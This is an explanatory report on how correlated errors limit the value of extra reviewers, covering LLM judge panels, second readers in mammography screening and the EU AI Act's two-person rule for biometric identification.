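The small model is wrong three times as often but catches slightly more of the leading model's errors. It also disputes almost a third of the right answers, so someone would have to settle 354 disagreements instead of 110. These are rough averages over several models. The better choice depends on how much work it takes to settle a dispute.

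Voting gave mixed results too. On one set of questions, the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a panel of eleven that included five small models. On a second set, about safety, the larger panel did better, at 71.3% to 68.0%.

In the best direct comparison between human and AI checkers, which uses Shi and colleagues' data, human panels were right on more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini was. But the models were about as accurate as the panels. A much more accurate AI could catch more errors than a person even if its mistakes were more like the first AI's. Giving both checkers the same known AI errors would show which catches more.

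### More reviewers of the same kind

Adding reviewers helps less when they tend to miss the same errors. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 0.8 probability of missing an AI error on a hard case. All three would miss it 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) if their misses were independent, but 80% of the time if they always missed the same errors.

The next table applies this to the example of hard and easy cases, in which the AI makes 996 errors in 100,000 cases. It assumes that one objection is enough to correct an error.

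| Reviewers | Errors left, by the multiplication rule | Errors left, if reviewers miss hard cases independently | Errors left, if they share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 657 | 657 |
| 2 | 10 | 513 | 641 |
| 3 | 1 | 410 | 640 |
| 10 | 0 | 86 | 640 |

When reviewers share a blind spot, the second reviewer removes 16 errors and the third removes about one. Each extra reviewer still costs as much as the first and may raise new false alarms.

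Real second readers usually fall between these extremes. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 Dutch mammograms. The first reader recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. A blinded second reader recalled another 612 women and found 82 more. That is a worthwhile 13% increase, but each extra cancer took 7.5 recalls to find, compared with 4.8 per cancer for the first reader.

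Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how much extra information a panel provides. If k reviewers have an average phi of φ between their errors, then

effective number of reviewers = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Kohli had nine language models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The average phi was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only about 2.6, because the formula approaches 1/phi as the number of models grows. The panel got 72.0% of 1,000 questions right, and its best member alone got 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their votes were independent. Asking the models to reason step by step first increased the overlap in their errors.

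Other panels give similar figures. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimates that 21 AI judges of product data amount to about 2.6 effective votes, with more overlap within model families (0.53) than between them (0.34). In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model were worth about 1.4 forecasters, and trading together they were no more accurate than a single copy. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, even though these models come from different companies. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

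The effective number doesn't predict a panel's accuracy. Hossain and colleagues caution that a panel worth 3.5 judges can't simply be replaced by three or four of its members, and the 21 judges in *SynthAVE* together outperformed every individual judge. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a panel of 15 did worse than its best member, and the paper concludes that improvement has to come from better models or from giving them reliable sources to consult.

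Errors seem to overlap less in human panels. Kohli estimates that ten people answering the same questions were worth four to six independent ones. But that study treated whatever most of 100 people had chosen as the right answer, so it can't detect errors that most people share.

### What the EU's two-person rule requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. The last requirement addresses the AI's influence on the reviewer, but the article contains nothing about cases that both would get wrong even if the reviewer hadn't seen the AI's answer.

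The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people, each with the necessary competence, training and authority, have separately checked and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The rule requires two people to work separately, but as with hospital double checks, this does not guarantee independent errors. The article doesn't require them to use different methods or information, or to judge the faces before learning that the system has reported a match. According to *Recital 73*, which explains the rule, both may belong to the same organisation, one may be the person operating the system, and it could be enough for the system to log their separate verifications automatically.

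Whether two people's errors are independent matters because matching unfamiliar faces is hard. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* notes that error rates of 10% to 20% are common even among professionals working in good conditions. Suppose each of two people would accept 20% of the system's wrong matches. If their errors are independent, 4% of the wrong matches get past both. If the same lookalikes fool both, 20% get past, and the second person catches no more than the first. Requiring both people to confirm a match also means that more correct matches are rejected. If each person wrongly rejects 20% of the correct matches, independently of the other, together they reject 36%.

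Competence is harder to judge than the rule suggests. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) asked people to find a passport applicant among eight faces picked by the software, or say the applicant was not there. Passport officers who did this work every day were no better than untrained people. Seven specialist examiners with much more training scored 20 percentage points higher.

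These requirements do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act, including remote biometric identification, apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 extended the earlier deadlines, according to the law firm Cooley.

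Much will depend on how regulators test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of options, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. An inspector with a checklist could confirm from the logs that two people approved each match. To find out whether the second person adds anything, the inspector would have to give both people a set of matches known to be wrong and count how many they both approve.
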